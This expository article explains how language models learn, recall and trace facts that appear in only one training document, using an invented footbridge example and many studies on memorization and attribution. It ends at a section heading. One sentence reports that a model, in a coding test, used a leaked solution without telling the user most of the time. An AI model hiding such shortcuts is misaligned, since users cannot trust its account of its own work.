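# How language models should handle facts found in only one training document

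## What a single-source fact is and what a model can do with it

Large language models are computer programs that continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People ask these chatbots factual questions, such as when something happened or who did it. Most of what the models can answer comes from the huge collection of documents their developers trained them on. A single-source fact is a fact that exactly one of those documents states, however often that document repeats it. The document might be a local newsletter, an obituary or a preprint (a scientific paper posted before peer review). A famous fact, such as the capital of France, appears in a great many documents.

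In an invented example, the newsletter of Tenney County printed this sentence: "The footbridge at Pell Creek opened in 1958, the work of a local carpenter named Orrin Haskett." No other document in the training data gives the year or the builder's name. A user asks a model when the bridge opened and who built it. The model may never have learned the answer. Even if it did, the newsletter may have misprinted the year, and nothing else in the training data would show the mistake. The writer of the article may also be the only person who ever looked the matter up, which raises the question of whether the model should credit them.

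### From the newsletter to the weights

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Software splits each document into tokens (words or parts of words), and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make small, for a document of n tokens, as

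L(θ) = −log [ f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · … · f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and f for the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "1958" a probability of 1% after the words "The footbridge at Pell Creek opened in", and a training step raises that to 2%. The year's share of the loss drops from about 4.6 to 3.9. The year enters the formula the same way "carpenter" and "the" do, with nothing to mark it as a fact.

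An exposure is one occasion in training when the model updates on text stating a fact. Parametric memory is what the model can later produce from its weights alone. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, describes knowledge in the weights as probability distributions rather than precise factual records. After one exposure to a sentence dating a footbridge to 1958, the model may give "1958" a slightly higher probability than before, while 1955 and 1962 remain plausible continuations. Later text can also undo this gain. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through pretraining, found that models kept both learning and forgetting them.

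Models recall facts much more reliably when the training data repeats them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall in OLMo, a model family whose developers publish the training data. On average, then, a model is less likely to recall a single-source fact, such as the footbridge's year, than a repeated one, but the correlation can't show whether a model learned that particular year.

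A model may store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether each model could complete a fact when given the passage leading up to it, then asked ordinary questions about the same fact. Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages, but without extra reasoning it reliably answered questions about only 63.3% of those. Models would probably do worse on both tests with facts from a county newsletter, because Wikipedia is a favoured training source and others copy it widely.

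### What post-training changes

After pretraining, a model goes through post-training, which shapes how it answers. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization, describes two usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers like those they rated highly.

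An influential view holds that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found partial support for this view in six openly available models. Simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal states whether statements with and without negation were true, yet several pretrained models answered badly until post-training corrected their answers. On a different task, telling human from AI writing, post-training made the answers worse on average. Post-training can therefore change a model's answers a great deal while leaving most of its internal states unchanged. The literature overview in *The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning may mostly teach a model to extract facts it learned in pretraining, and that using it to add new facts is slow and can cause hallucinations, which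 are plausible falsehoods stated by a model (some researchers prefer the word confabulation).

Post-training adds little knowledge, but it can add falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models with reinforcement learning on factual questions. They rewarded only the final answer, so reasoning that contained false statements was still rewarded if it led to the right answer. In multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of these falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods on questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same when the model had immediately retracted the falsehood. The effect is modest, and picking a false option from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, but a model that considers 1962 before correctly answering 1958 could in principle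 learn both dates.

Post-training also tends to hurt calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 40% chance of being correct, 40% of them are correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, and post-training worsens their calibration even where it improves accuracy.

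### Memory and retrieval

With retrieval, a model does not have to rely on memory. Software fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. The model's input then includes the text of the newsletter article, along with its title and date.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measured the difference in nanochat, a family of small models with a fully public training corpus, using real search queries whose answers appear in that corpus. One model with 2.2 billion weights answered 25.0% correctly from memory and 50.3% correctly when the prompt included a passage from its training data. From memory, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in over 50 documents as on answers found in one to five. Including a passage narrowed that gap but did not close it. Because the study groups answers found in one document with those found in up to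 five, it gives no separate figure for single-source facts.

A model that is good at recalling facts from memory is not necessarily good at finding them with search. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored 15 models from that year on a memory test and a search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The two tests used different questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the memory test and thirteenth on the search test.

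### One document, one exposure, one origin, one source

People often say that a model "saw something once". The phrase can mean four different things.

"Single-source" can mean that only one document in the training data contains the fact. The definition of a single-source fact uses this sense, which is based on the number of texts.

"Single-source" can mean one exposure, a count of training events rather than documents. The two counts differ whenever developers train on their data more than once. Carlini and colleagues learned from GPT-2's developers that OpenAI trained the 2019 model for roughly 12 passes over the same text. A page that appeared once in the collection therefore gave about 12 exposures.

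"Single-source" can mean that a fact has one origin, however many documents repeat it. If a tourist site and two genealogy pages copied the bridge's opening year, 1958, from the newsletter, the training data would contain four documents but only one person's research. The copies would not corroborate the date, because corroboration requires a second source that did not take the claim from the first. Developers now make such copies themselves. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes training on several machine-made rephrasings of each document, and *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes using a model to rewrite every document in four styles. Rewriting the newsletter article in four styles would turn one training text into five. By a strict count of documents, the opening year may then no longer be a single-source fact, even though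 the rewrites add no new evidence for it. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduces the number of copies, but a filter that looks for identical wording can miss a paraphrase.

Finally, it can mean that only one source exists in the world, which training data cannot establish. The county may have Haskett's invoice, and the bridge may have a plaque. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that the company's web crawler does not access pages behind a password or sign-in, which rules out many newspaper archives. A model that called the newsletter "the only source" would be claiming more than its training could support.

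The best-known formal definition in this area counts documents. Carlini and colleagues call a string s extractable if some prompt makes s the model's most likely continuation. A model has k-eidetically memorized s if s is extractable and appears in at most k training examples:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

X is the training data and each x is one example, which for GPT-2 meant one whole web page. The formula counts the pages that contain s, so a page that prints the string 20 times adds only one to the count, and k = 1 still holds. With 12 passes over the data, training would have processed that string 240 times. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) restates the condition as a string that "appears at most k times in the training set", and by that wording the same page would need k = 20.

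The definition also covers strings, which are different from facts. The string "1958" appears in countless documents, but its connection with Pell Creek is rare. A model could learn that connection without being able to recite the newsletter's sentence. Reciting it would be verbatim reproduction, which means repeating a long stretch of a training document word for word. Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could do this with text from a single page.

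### What the model can answer

Asked about the bridge, a model has seven broad options.

| Answer | What the user might read | What is good or bad about it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with credit | "1958, by Orrin Haskett, according to the Tenney County newsletter." | The user gets the fact and a way to check it, provided the credit is accurate too. |
| Correct, without credit | "It opened in 1958. Orrin Haskett built it." | The user gets the fact but cannot tell that it rests on one document, and the writer goes unmentioned. |
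| Copied wording | The newsletter's own sentence, or its whole paragraph | It is faithful to the document, but it takes the writer's prose along with the fact. |
| Hallucinated year | "It opened in 1962." | The user leaves with a false date that looks as solid as a true one. |
| Hedged answer | "Probably the late 1950s, but I'm not sure." | It helps if the doubt matches the real chance of error, and is useless if the model hedges everything. |
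| Abstention | "I don't know." | It misleads nobody, but it withholds the fact if the model had in fact learned it. |
| Search | The model looks for the newsletter and answers from what it finds | It can put a checkable source in front of the user, at some cost in time, if the newsletter is still online. |

"Correct" in the table means that the answer agrees with the newsletter. If the newsletter has the wrong year, the first three answers are false. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model remembered the fact. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model may instead have reasoned its way to the answer or guessed, and a model that has learned roughly when counties built footbridges will sometimes guess 1958 by luck.

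Standard tests don't distinguish between these options. On the memory test in its system card, Anthropic grades each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention, so credited, uncredited and copied answers can all earn the same mark. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for nearly the same net score. A separate test checked whether models gave credit in coding tasks where the files contained the solution. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This task is very different from recalling a newsletter, but the result suggests that models won't give credit by default.

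### Who makes the choice

Developers choose the training documents, whether to remove copies or add rephrasings, and whether the model can search. Post-training teams choose which answers to reward. Evaluators decide what earns a good score, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes much of the hallucination problem to that choice. It compares a hypothetical model that signals uncertainty whenever it is unsure with a similar model that always guesses. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guesser scores higher because some guesses are correct, while "I don't know" never earns credit. How often such guesses arise depends partly on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions the training data answer exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Theorists use this rate to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next question drawn is one the data never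 answered.

The model makes the last choice when it answers, and it has no record of how many documents stated a fact, which would help a great deal. It does have a weak signal of how often terms appeared in training. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, could estimate from a model's internal states how often a term had occurred in pretraining. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, had OLMo models judge which of two people, places or products was more popular, and compared the resulting rankings with counts from the training data. For the larger model, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.795 over all the names and 0.308 among the rarest. The signal is weakest for rare names, where single-source facts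 would be found, and because the counts are of mentions, it could not distinguish one page with 20 mentions from 20 pages with one each.

Asking the model where it got an answer does not recover the missing information. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies whether models can report if an answer came from a document in the prompt or from what they already knew. A model that answers "Paris" may report the document as its source if the document supports the answer, or its own knowledge if the document is irrelevant. Even a correct report of "my own knowledge" does not identify the training document, such as a newsletter, that contained the fact. Attribution requires telling the reader which document or author a statement comes from, so this report is not enough. Someone with access to the training data can attempt tracing, which means finding the training documents that contain, or influenced,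 a given output.

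## Finding and counting the training documents behind a fact

A model's developer holds its training data, and a few developers publish theirs. An auditor with that data can search for documents that state a fact to see whether the fact has only one source. The auditor can also search for documents that made the model more likely to give its answer. Experiments with both kinds of search have shown that the document that states a fact is often not the one that most influenced the answer.

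### Searching for the exact words

A corpus of a trillion tokens is too large to scan for every question, so the auditor indexes it in advance. The usual index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of "Orrin Haskett" in one block of the list. Software finds the block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, and the block's length is the number of occurrences. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, works this way. It counts occurrences, so the auditor still has to check how many documents they come from.

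*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built on infini-gram that traces a chatbot's whole answer back to its training data. Suppose an OLMo model had trained on the Tenney County newsletter and answered, "Orrin Haskett built the footbridge at Pell Creek, which opened in 1958." The tool would trace this answer in five steps.

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest stretch of text that occurs word for word in the training data. It drops stretches that lie inside longer ones, and it does not let a match run past the end of a sentence. This might leave "Orrin Haskett", "footbridge at Pell Creek" and "which opened in 1958".
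2. It keeps the rarest stretches, or spans. To score a span, it multiplies together the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. This answer would keep two, probably the names of the builder and the bridge.
3. It retrieves up to 10 passages containing each span, choosing 10 at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and passages that come from the same document.
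5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, using BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight.

The first step needs only one lookup per position in the answer. The text from that position to the end of the answer seldom occurs in full in the corpus, but the lookup shows where it would fall in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that point has the longest match with the beginning of the text.

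The rule that keeps only the longest match can hide the document the auditor wants. For example, a hiking guide in the corpus might contain the sentence "Cross the footbridge at Pell Creek and turn left." The guide would match one more word of the answer than the newsletter does, because the newsletter's sentence starts with a capital "The". The tool would keep the longer match, which leads only to the guide, and would find the newsletter only through Haskett's name. An auditor who wants a count should therefore also search directly for short, distinctive phrases.

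A match also isn't evidence that the answer is right. If the model had answered 1962, the search would still have found the newsletter through the same two names. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as support for the output or as its cause.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt it as an open program, SimpleTrace, to measure how much models copy. SimpleTrace merges two overlapping spans only if the combined text occurs in the corpus, because the original method can highlight a passage that no document contains. The index for Dolma 3, the OLMo 3 model's training corpus of roughly 6 trillion tokens, fills 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 processor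 hours to build.

To validate SimpleTrace, Barmina and colleagues copied 360 pieces of text from documents in three corpora and searched for them. The program found the exact text every time and returned the document it came from in 357 cases. The other three texts each occurred in more than 10 documents, and the program's sample of those documents did not include the original. The search is therefore close to perfect for text that occurs once and that the auditor can quote exactly. The test did not cover facts that a document states in other words.

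### When the wording changes

A fact is single-source if only one training document states it, in any wording. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies facts that occur once in training and follows earlier theory in treating paraphrases as the same statement. An exact text search misses these paraphrases.

Even small edits make the true source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace's method on program code with renamed variables. Each new name split a match in two, eventually leaving only short fragments that many documents share. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, the method ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did. It did better only on 7-token excerpts, which seldom contained a renamed variable. A copy of the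 newsletter article that spelled the builder's name "Orin Hasket" would break a match in the same way.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches for near matches instead. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and accepts passages with a few words replaced, added or missing. Checking every variant of a phrase would take far too long, so the program builds variants word by word. For "olympics gold medal", it lists words close to "olympics" and discards any that don't appear in the corpus. It then extends the rest with words close to "gold" and discards any phrases that don't appear, before moving on to "medal". It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, using a 21.6-terabyte index.

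The program catches misspellings and light edits, but it can also match similar wording that states a different fact. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 on its similarity scale, where identical phrases score 1. Likewise, a search for the newsletter's statement that the footbridge dates from 1958 could return a page that dates it to 1962. The program is also sensitive to word order, so it can miss a rearranged sentence.

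Another approach is to search for the people, places and things involved, regardless of wording. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. They first used a program called an entity linker to mark every such name in 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

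The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, a count of three means about one document that states the fact. They also deleted all the counted documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many documents but barely changed on questions with few, which the original model had also answered badly. This is good evidence that the counts matter for common facts, but it can't confirm that they matter for rare ones.

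To see how the methods differ, suppose that the corpus holds five documents mentioning Haskett or his bridge, all of them invented.

| Document | States who built it and when? | Exact search for "footbridge at Pell Creek" | Search for "Pell Creek" and "Orrin Haskett" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter: "The footbridge at Pell Creek opened in 1958, the work of a local carpenter named Orrin Haskett." | Yes | Found | Found |
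| Hiking guide: "Cross the footbridge at Pell Creek and turn left." | No | Found | Missed |
| Church history: "Orrin Haskett's bridge over Pell Creek opened in 1958." | Yes | Missed | Found |
| Family tree: "Orrin Haskett, carpenter, born near Pell Creek." | No | Missed | Found |
| Spanish leaflet: "El puente de Pell Creek, obra de Orrin Haskett, abrió en 1958." | Yes | Missed | Found |

Three documents in this corpus state the fact. The exact search finds only one of them, which would wrongly suggest that the fact is single-source. The search for both names finds all three, plus the family tree. It finds the Spanish leaflet only because the names are spelled the same in Spanish, and it would miss a Russian or Chinese translation.

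Entity linkers can in principle solve the problem of names, because they replace each name with an identifier that does not depend on spelling or language. *LMEnt* tested this on English Wikipedia by combining Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Over 97% of the passages it retrieved for an entity were about that entity, even when it retrieved many. The figure was 84% for a search on the exact name and 27% for a search that added nicknames and ignored capital letters, since a word like "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. But the identifiers come from Wikidata, a public database of notable people, places and things. A carpenter mentioned in one newsletter would probably have no entry, so a plain search may work better if the carpenter's name is unusual.

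A person or a program has to read the candidate documents, however the auditor collects them. Gu and colleagues automated this reading for nanochat's training data. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents and kept those containing the expected answer. They then gave a language model the 256 words on either side of the answer to judge whether the passage answered the question. Of 3,610 real search queries, 73.9% had a document containing the answer's wording, but only 66.2% had one that passed the check. For a question about a Justin Bieber song, one page that failed mentioned Rihanna in a sentence about Icelandic musicians.

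To test their labels, Gu and colleagues asked a nanochat model the questions for which they had found no supporting document. It answered 0.8% of the search queries correctly, which suggests that they had not missed many well-supported answers. The result is weaker evidence about rare answers, because a model this small would often get those wrong even if a training document contained them. Their method can also miss a document outside the top 100, or one that gives the answer in an unexpected form, such as "four years after the flood of 1954".

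Any of these searches can turn up a second document, but none can rule one out. An auditor of the footbridge fact could search for both names, try misspellings and near matches, read every hit, and report finding one document, along with a list of the searches tried.

### Which documents moved the answer

Finding the newsletter in the corpus does not show that the model learned the date from it. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the newsletter and see whether it still answers 1958, but doing this for each document would take far too much compute. Influence functions instead estimate the result from the model that has already been trained.

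They rely on gradients. The gradient of the loss on a piece of text has one number for each of the model's weights, showing how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses it to decide which way to move the weights. If the newsletter article and the answer "1958" have similar gradients, a training step on the article also makes "1958" more likely. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, score each training passage z against a question and its answer q as

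I(z, q) = G(z) · G(q)

G is the gradient after it has been corrected in several ways, compressed, and scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A score near 1 means the passage and the answer would move the weights in almost the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are mostly unrelated.

The first large test of such methods on facts was discouraging. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) taught a model facts from known sentences and then tried to recover those sentences. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which averages the points earned on each question: 1 if the highest-ranked correct sentence comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. BM25, which compares words and does not use the model, scored 0.78,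 while the best method that used the model's gradients and internal states scored 0.68.

Part of the reason is what Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model has already learned a fact, another sentence stating it hardly changes the weights, so its gradient is close to zero. They repeated the test with invented facts, which the model could not have learned earlier, and varied the wording so that matching words helped less. The gradient method then scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. But each invented fact had about 62 matching training examples, and the method needed to rank only one of them first, whereas a single-source fact has only one matching example to find.

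Chang and colleagues scaled the idea up to pretraining with a method called TrackStar. They ran it on a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data. Even with each gradient compressed to 65,536 numbers, the index filled 87 terabytes. Over about 5,400 facts, TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank for passages that state the fact was 0.338, and BM25's was 0.687. A fact earns a full point only when the top-ranked passage states it, so for about two thirds of the facts or more, the passage with the highest estimated influence did not state the fact. An automatic judge decided which passages stated the facts, and it was wrong in a little over a tenth of the cases that people checked.

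These high rankings had some basis. When Chang and colleagues gave the trained model one more training step on each of TrackStar's top ten passages, the probability of the right answer rose by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's top ten, which stated the fact more often. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact also raised the probability less than TrackStar's top results did. But because the extra step came after training had finished, it measures what a passage would still add, and a document that had already taught the model the fact might now add very little.

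Some of the influential passages show how a model can reach an answer without any document that states it. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have answered correctly because it associates the first name with Ethiopia. Partial matches like this were more common for rarer facts. Other influential passages were noise. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about video games and comics. As models grew and trained for longer, the top passages stated the fact more often.

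For the footbridge, TrackStar might therefore rank an article about another footbridge that opened in 1958 above the newsletter. The newsletter could still be the only source, since the other article doesn't mention Pell Creek. The ranking could mean that the model was partly guessing from what it knew about footbridges. If the model had wrongly answered 1962, an exact search would find no document that gives that year for this bridge, but influence scores might identify the articles on 1960s bridges that led to the guess.

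*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies some causes of the errors by testing tracing with invented facts, whose only possible sources are the documents that state them. Redundant text and distracting documents both made tracing worse. The usual methods average over all of a document's tokens, so one sentence about a bridge could have little effect on a long newsletter's score. Scoring tokens separately and adding up only the highest scores improved the results. A single-source fact has no redundant copies, which may help, but a web-sized corpus contains many distracting documents.

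The scores also may not reliably predict what removing a document would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which estimated influence only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on a small model in which removing the 10% of documents scored as most influential on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, partly because common function words and stray tokens had distorted the scores. Earlier work had suggested that the scores mostly reflect the surface form of a text. *Under the Influence* (2026), the first systematic evaluation of influence functions on language models' pretraining data, checks whether the top-scoring documents contain the fact in question. For now, a high score for the newsletter is a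 reason to suspect that the model learned the date there, but a low score does not rule it out.

### When the training data is secret

For most commercial models, only the developer can run these searches, so outsiders have to use substitutes. The developer could run the searches and publish the counts, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can estimate document counts from a public corpus. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a smaller public collection, and put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainty. They had some grounds for the method, because when they ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents, the rankings from five public corpora agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But most of those questions had between 100 and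 100,000 relevant documents. The agreement may not extend to a fact found only in one county newsletter, because it is largely chance whether a particular crawl includes that newsletter. Scaling can't correct for this, because a count of zero stays at zero, and a count of one becomes ten if the secret corpus is ten times larger.

Researchers can also compare a model's output with a large snapshot of the web. As Barmina and colleagues point out, this gives only a lower bound on how much training text the model reproduces, because the snapshot may lack documents that the developer used. Membership inference is a way to infer from a model's behaviour, such as the probabilities it assigns, whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers dispute how well it works on language models. Even a reliable test could only check documents the auditor already had, so it could confirm that the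 newsletter was in the training data but could not show that no other document there states the date.

Popularity figures are weaker evidence still. Web search hit counts reflect today's web rather than the developer's collection, and search engines may leave out results for speed or profit. *LMEnt* found that Wikipedia page views predicted a model's accuracy less well than the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Citation counts have a similar flaw, because a preprint with a thousand citations can still contain a measurement that no other document repeats.

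## Judging whether a model has learned a fact from one document

Even if an auditor searches the training data and finds the footbridge's opening year in only one document, the Tenney County newsletter, the model may not have learned it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add invented facts to the training data, so that they know how many times the model trained on each one. A single exposure makes the right answer more probable, but seldom by enough for the model to give it reliably, and later training gradually erases the gain.

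### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) give the standard picture in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, saved at three points in pretraining, and resumed training on the original data with 120 passages added. GPT-4 had written the passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. The models trained on 40 of the passages once, on another 40 ten times in identical wording, and on the remaining 40 ten times in a new wording each time. Repeats came 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens.

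Each passage had 15 test sentences with the ending removed, 1,800 in all. Five came straight from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine facts from different parts of it. After every training step, the researchers recorded the logarithm of the probability the model gave each missing ending.

This log-probability rose sharply soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell as the model trained on other text. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined facts. The larger model gained more than the smaller one. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than it had at 170 billion, so extra pretraining doesn't seem to help a model learn facts faster.

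Chang and colleagues defined two measures, effectivity for the size of the jump and retainability for the share of it that survives:

effectivity = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)

retainability after t steps = [ℓ(t steps after the peak) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the missing ending. The peak is the highest value of ℓ in the 50 steps after the exposure. The rise takes several steps because the training procedure carries part of each weight update over into the next ones. For a passage the model trained on ten times, retainability compares the peak after the last exposure with ℓ before the first.

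Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The footbridge at Pell Creek opened in". It gives "1958" a probability of 1% before it trains on the newsletter and 4% at the peak. The natural logarithms are −4.61 and −3.22, so the effectivity is 1.39. If the probability later falls to 2%, its logarithm is −3.91. The model has then kept 0.70 of the 1.39 gain, so the retainability is about 0.5.

Retainability fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak grew tenfold. The paper calls this a power law, although it fits a straight line against the logarithm of time. For the 7-billion-weight model midway through pretraining, retainability fell by about 0.25 per tenfold increase, measured on copied sentences after ten identical exposures. If the footbridge's year faded at that rate, and half the gain remained after 100 steps, a quarter would remain after 1,000 steps and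 nothing after 10,000. The probability of "1958" would fall from 2% at 100 steps to about 1.4% at 1,000 and back to 1% at 10,000.

The researchers extended such lines to estimate when a gain would disappear completely. In the case just described, this was after about 100 billion further tokens. Across all the conditions they tested on the larger model at the normal batch size, the estimates ranged from about 70 billion to just over a trillion tokens. They suggest that a fact has to recur within this interval for its gains to build up, and they call the longest interval that works the learnability threshold. A newsletter article that appears once in a run of several trillion tokens would appear far too rarely. It would have a better chance of being learned if it appeared near the end of the run, when little training remained to wear the gain away.

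The threshold is a rough guess. The researchers followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so 100 billion is a long extrapolation. They gave forgetting rates only for the passages with ten exposures, and a gain from one exposure might fade differently. The threshold also depends on how developers train the model: using a sixteenth as many texts in each step made it dozens of times lower. The study measured probabilities without having the models produce answers, so it can't show how large a gain a model needs to answer correctly.

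### How many exposures a reliable answer takes

In early controlled studies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic documents with a fixed structure and found that about 1,000 exposures to a fact produced nearly perfect memory of it. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) summarize these studies in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, and found about the same number in their own test under more natural conditions.

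Researchers pretrained models with 360 million weights on ordinary web text mixed with short documents about invented things. One of the 2,048 invented facts was that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. Blog posts, advertisements and forum replies stated the fact in different words. The researchers tested the models with four-choice questions that never appeared in training. In English, accuracy was 34% with no exposures, a little above the 25% expected from random guessing. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, quickly over the first 300, and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000.

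These models were small, and a larger model might need fewer exposures. They also chose from four answers, which is easier than producing one, so a model answering without options might need more. But one exposure is so far below 1,000 that it is very unlikely to be enough for a reliable answer in models like these.

Exposures in another language may add almost nothing. In a 360-million-weight model trained on English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues estimated that one exposure to a fact in one language was worth 0.9% of an exposure in the other, which was indistinguishable from zero. With 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. They attributed this to the lack of shared tokens, because facts also failed to transfer between two copies of English with separate sets of tokens. They didn't test Spanish and English, but those languages share an alphabet and therefore many tokens, so a Spanish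 leaflet about the footbridge might help more than an Arabic one.

None of this gives a figure for exactly one exposure, but Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, allow a rough estimate. They trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million weights, on a single pass through English Wikipedia. For each fact in a multiple-choice test, they counted the Wikipedia sentences that mention both of the things it connects, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. They then fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after x such sentences:

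F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns, and ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. With no sentences, the formula gives a 12% chance of a correct answer, which comes from guesswork and related knowledge. One sentence raises that chance to 17% for the least efficient model and 19% for the most efficient. Ten sentences raise it to 34% for the most efficient model.

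One occurrence adds perhaps five to seven percentage points to accuracy. The estimate is loose, partly because a sentence can mention an aircraft and its manufacturer without connecting them. The curve also underestimates accuracy on common facts. It predicts only 71% for the most efficient model at 10,000 occurrences, but that model correctly answered 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 occurrences.

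*LMEnt* tracked a model with 1 billion weights as it trained on Wikipedia, testing it every 20,000 steps. The model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. The study examined whether this depended on how passages refer to people and things, such as by full name or just as "he". This did not explain which rare facts the model learned, because their passages used full names whether or not the model answered correctly. When the model sees a fact during training may matter more, but the study leaves the question open.

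It is unclear how much a larger model would help. *LMEnt* compared models of 170 million to 1 billion weights and found that size hardly affected accuracy on facts found in fewer than 100 passages. Christoph and colleagues tested even smaller models and found that the larger ones did better on the rarer facts in their study. Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. The *LMEnt* models had to produce the answer, while the models in the other study only had to rank it above the alternatives, so a slightly stronger memory could improve their scores.

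### Why varied wording beats repetition

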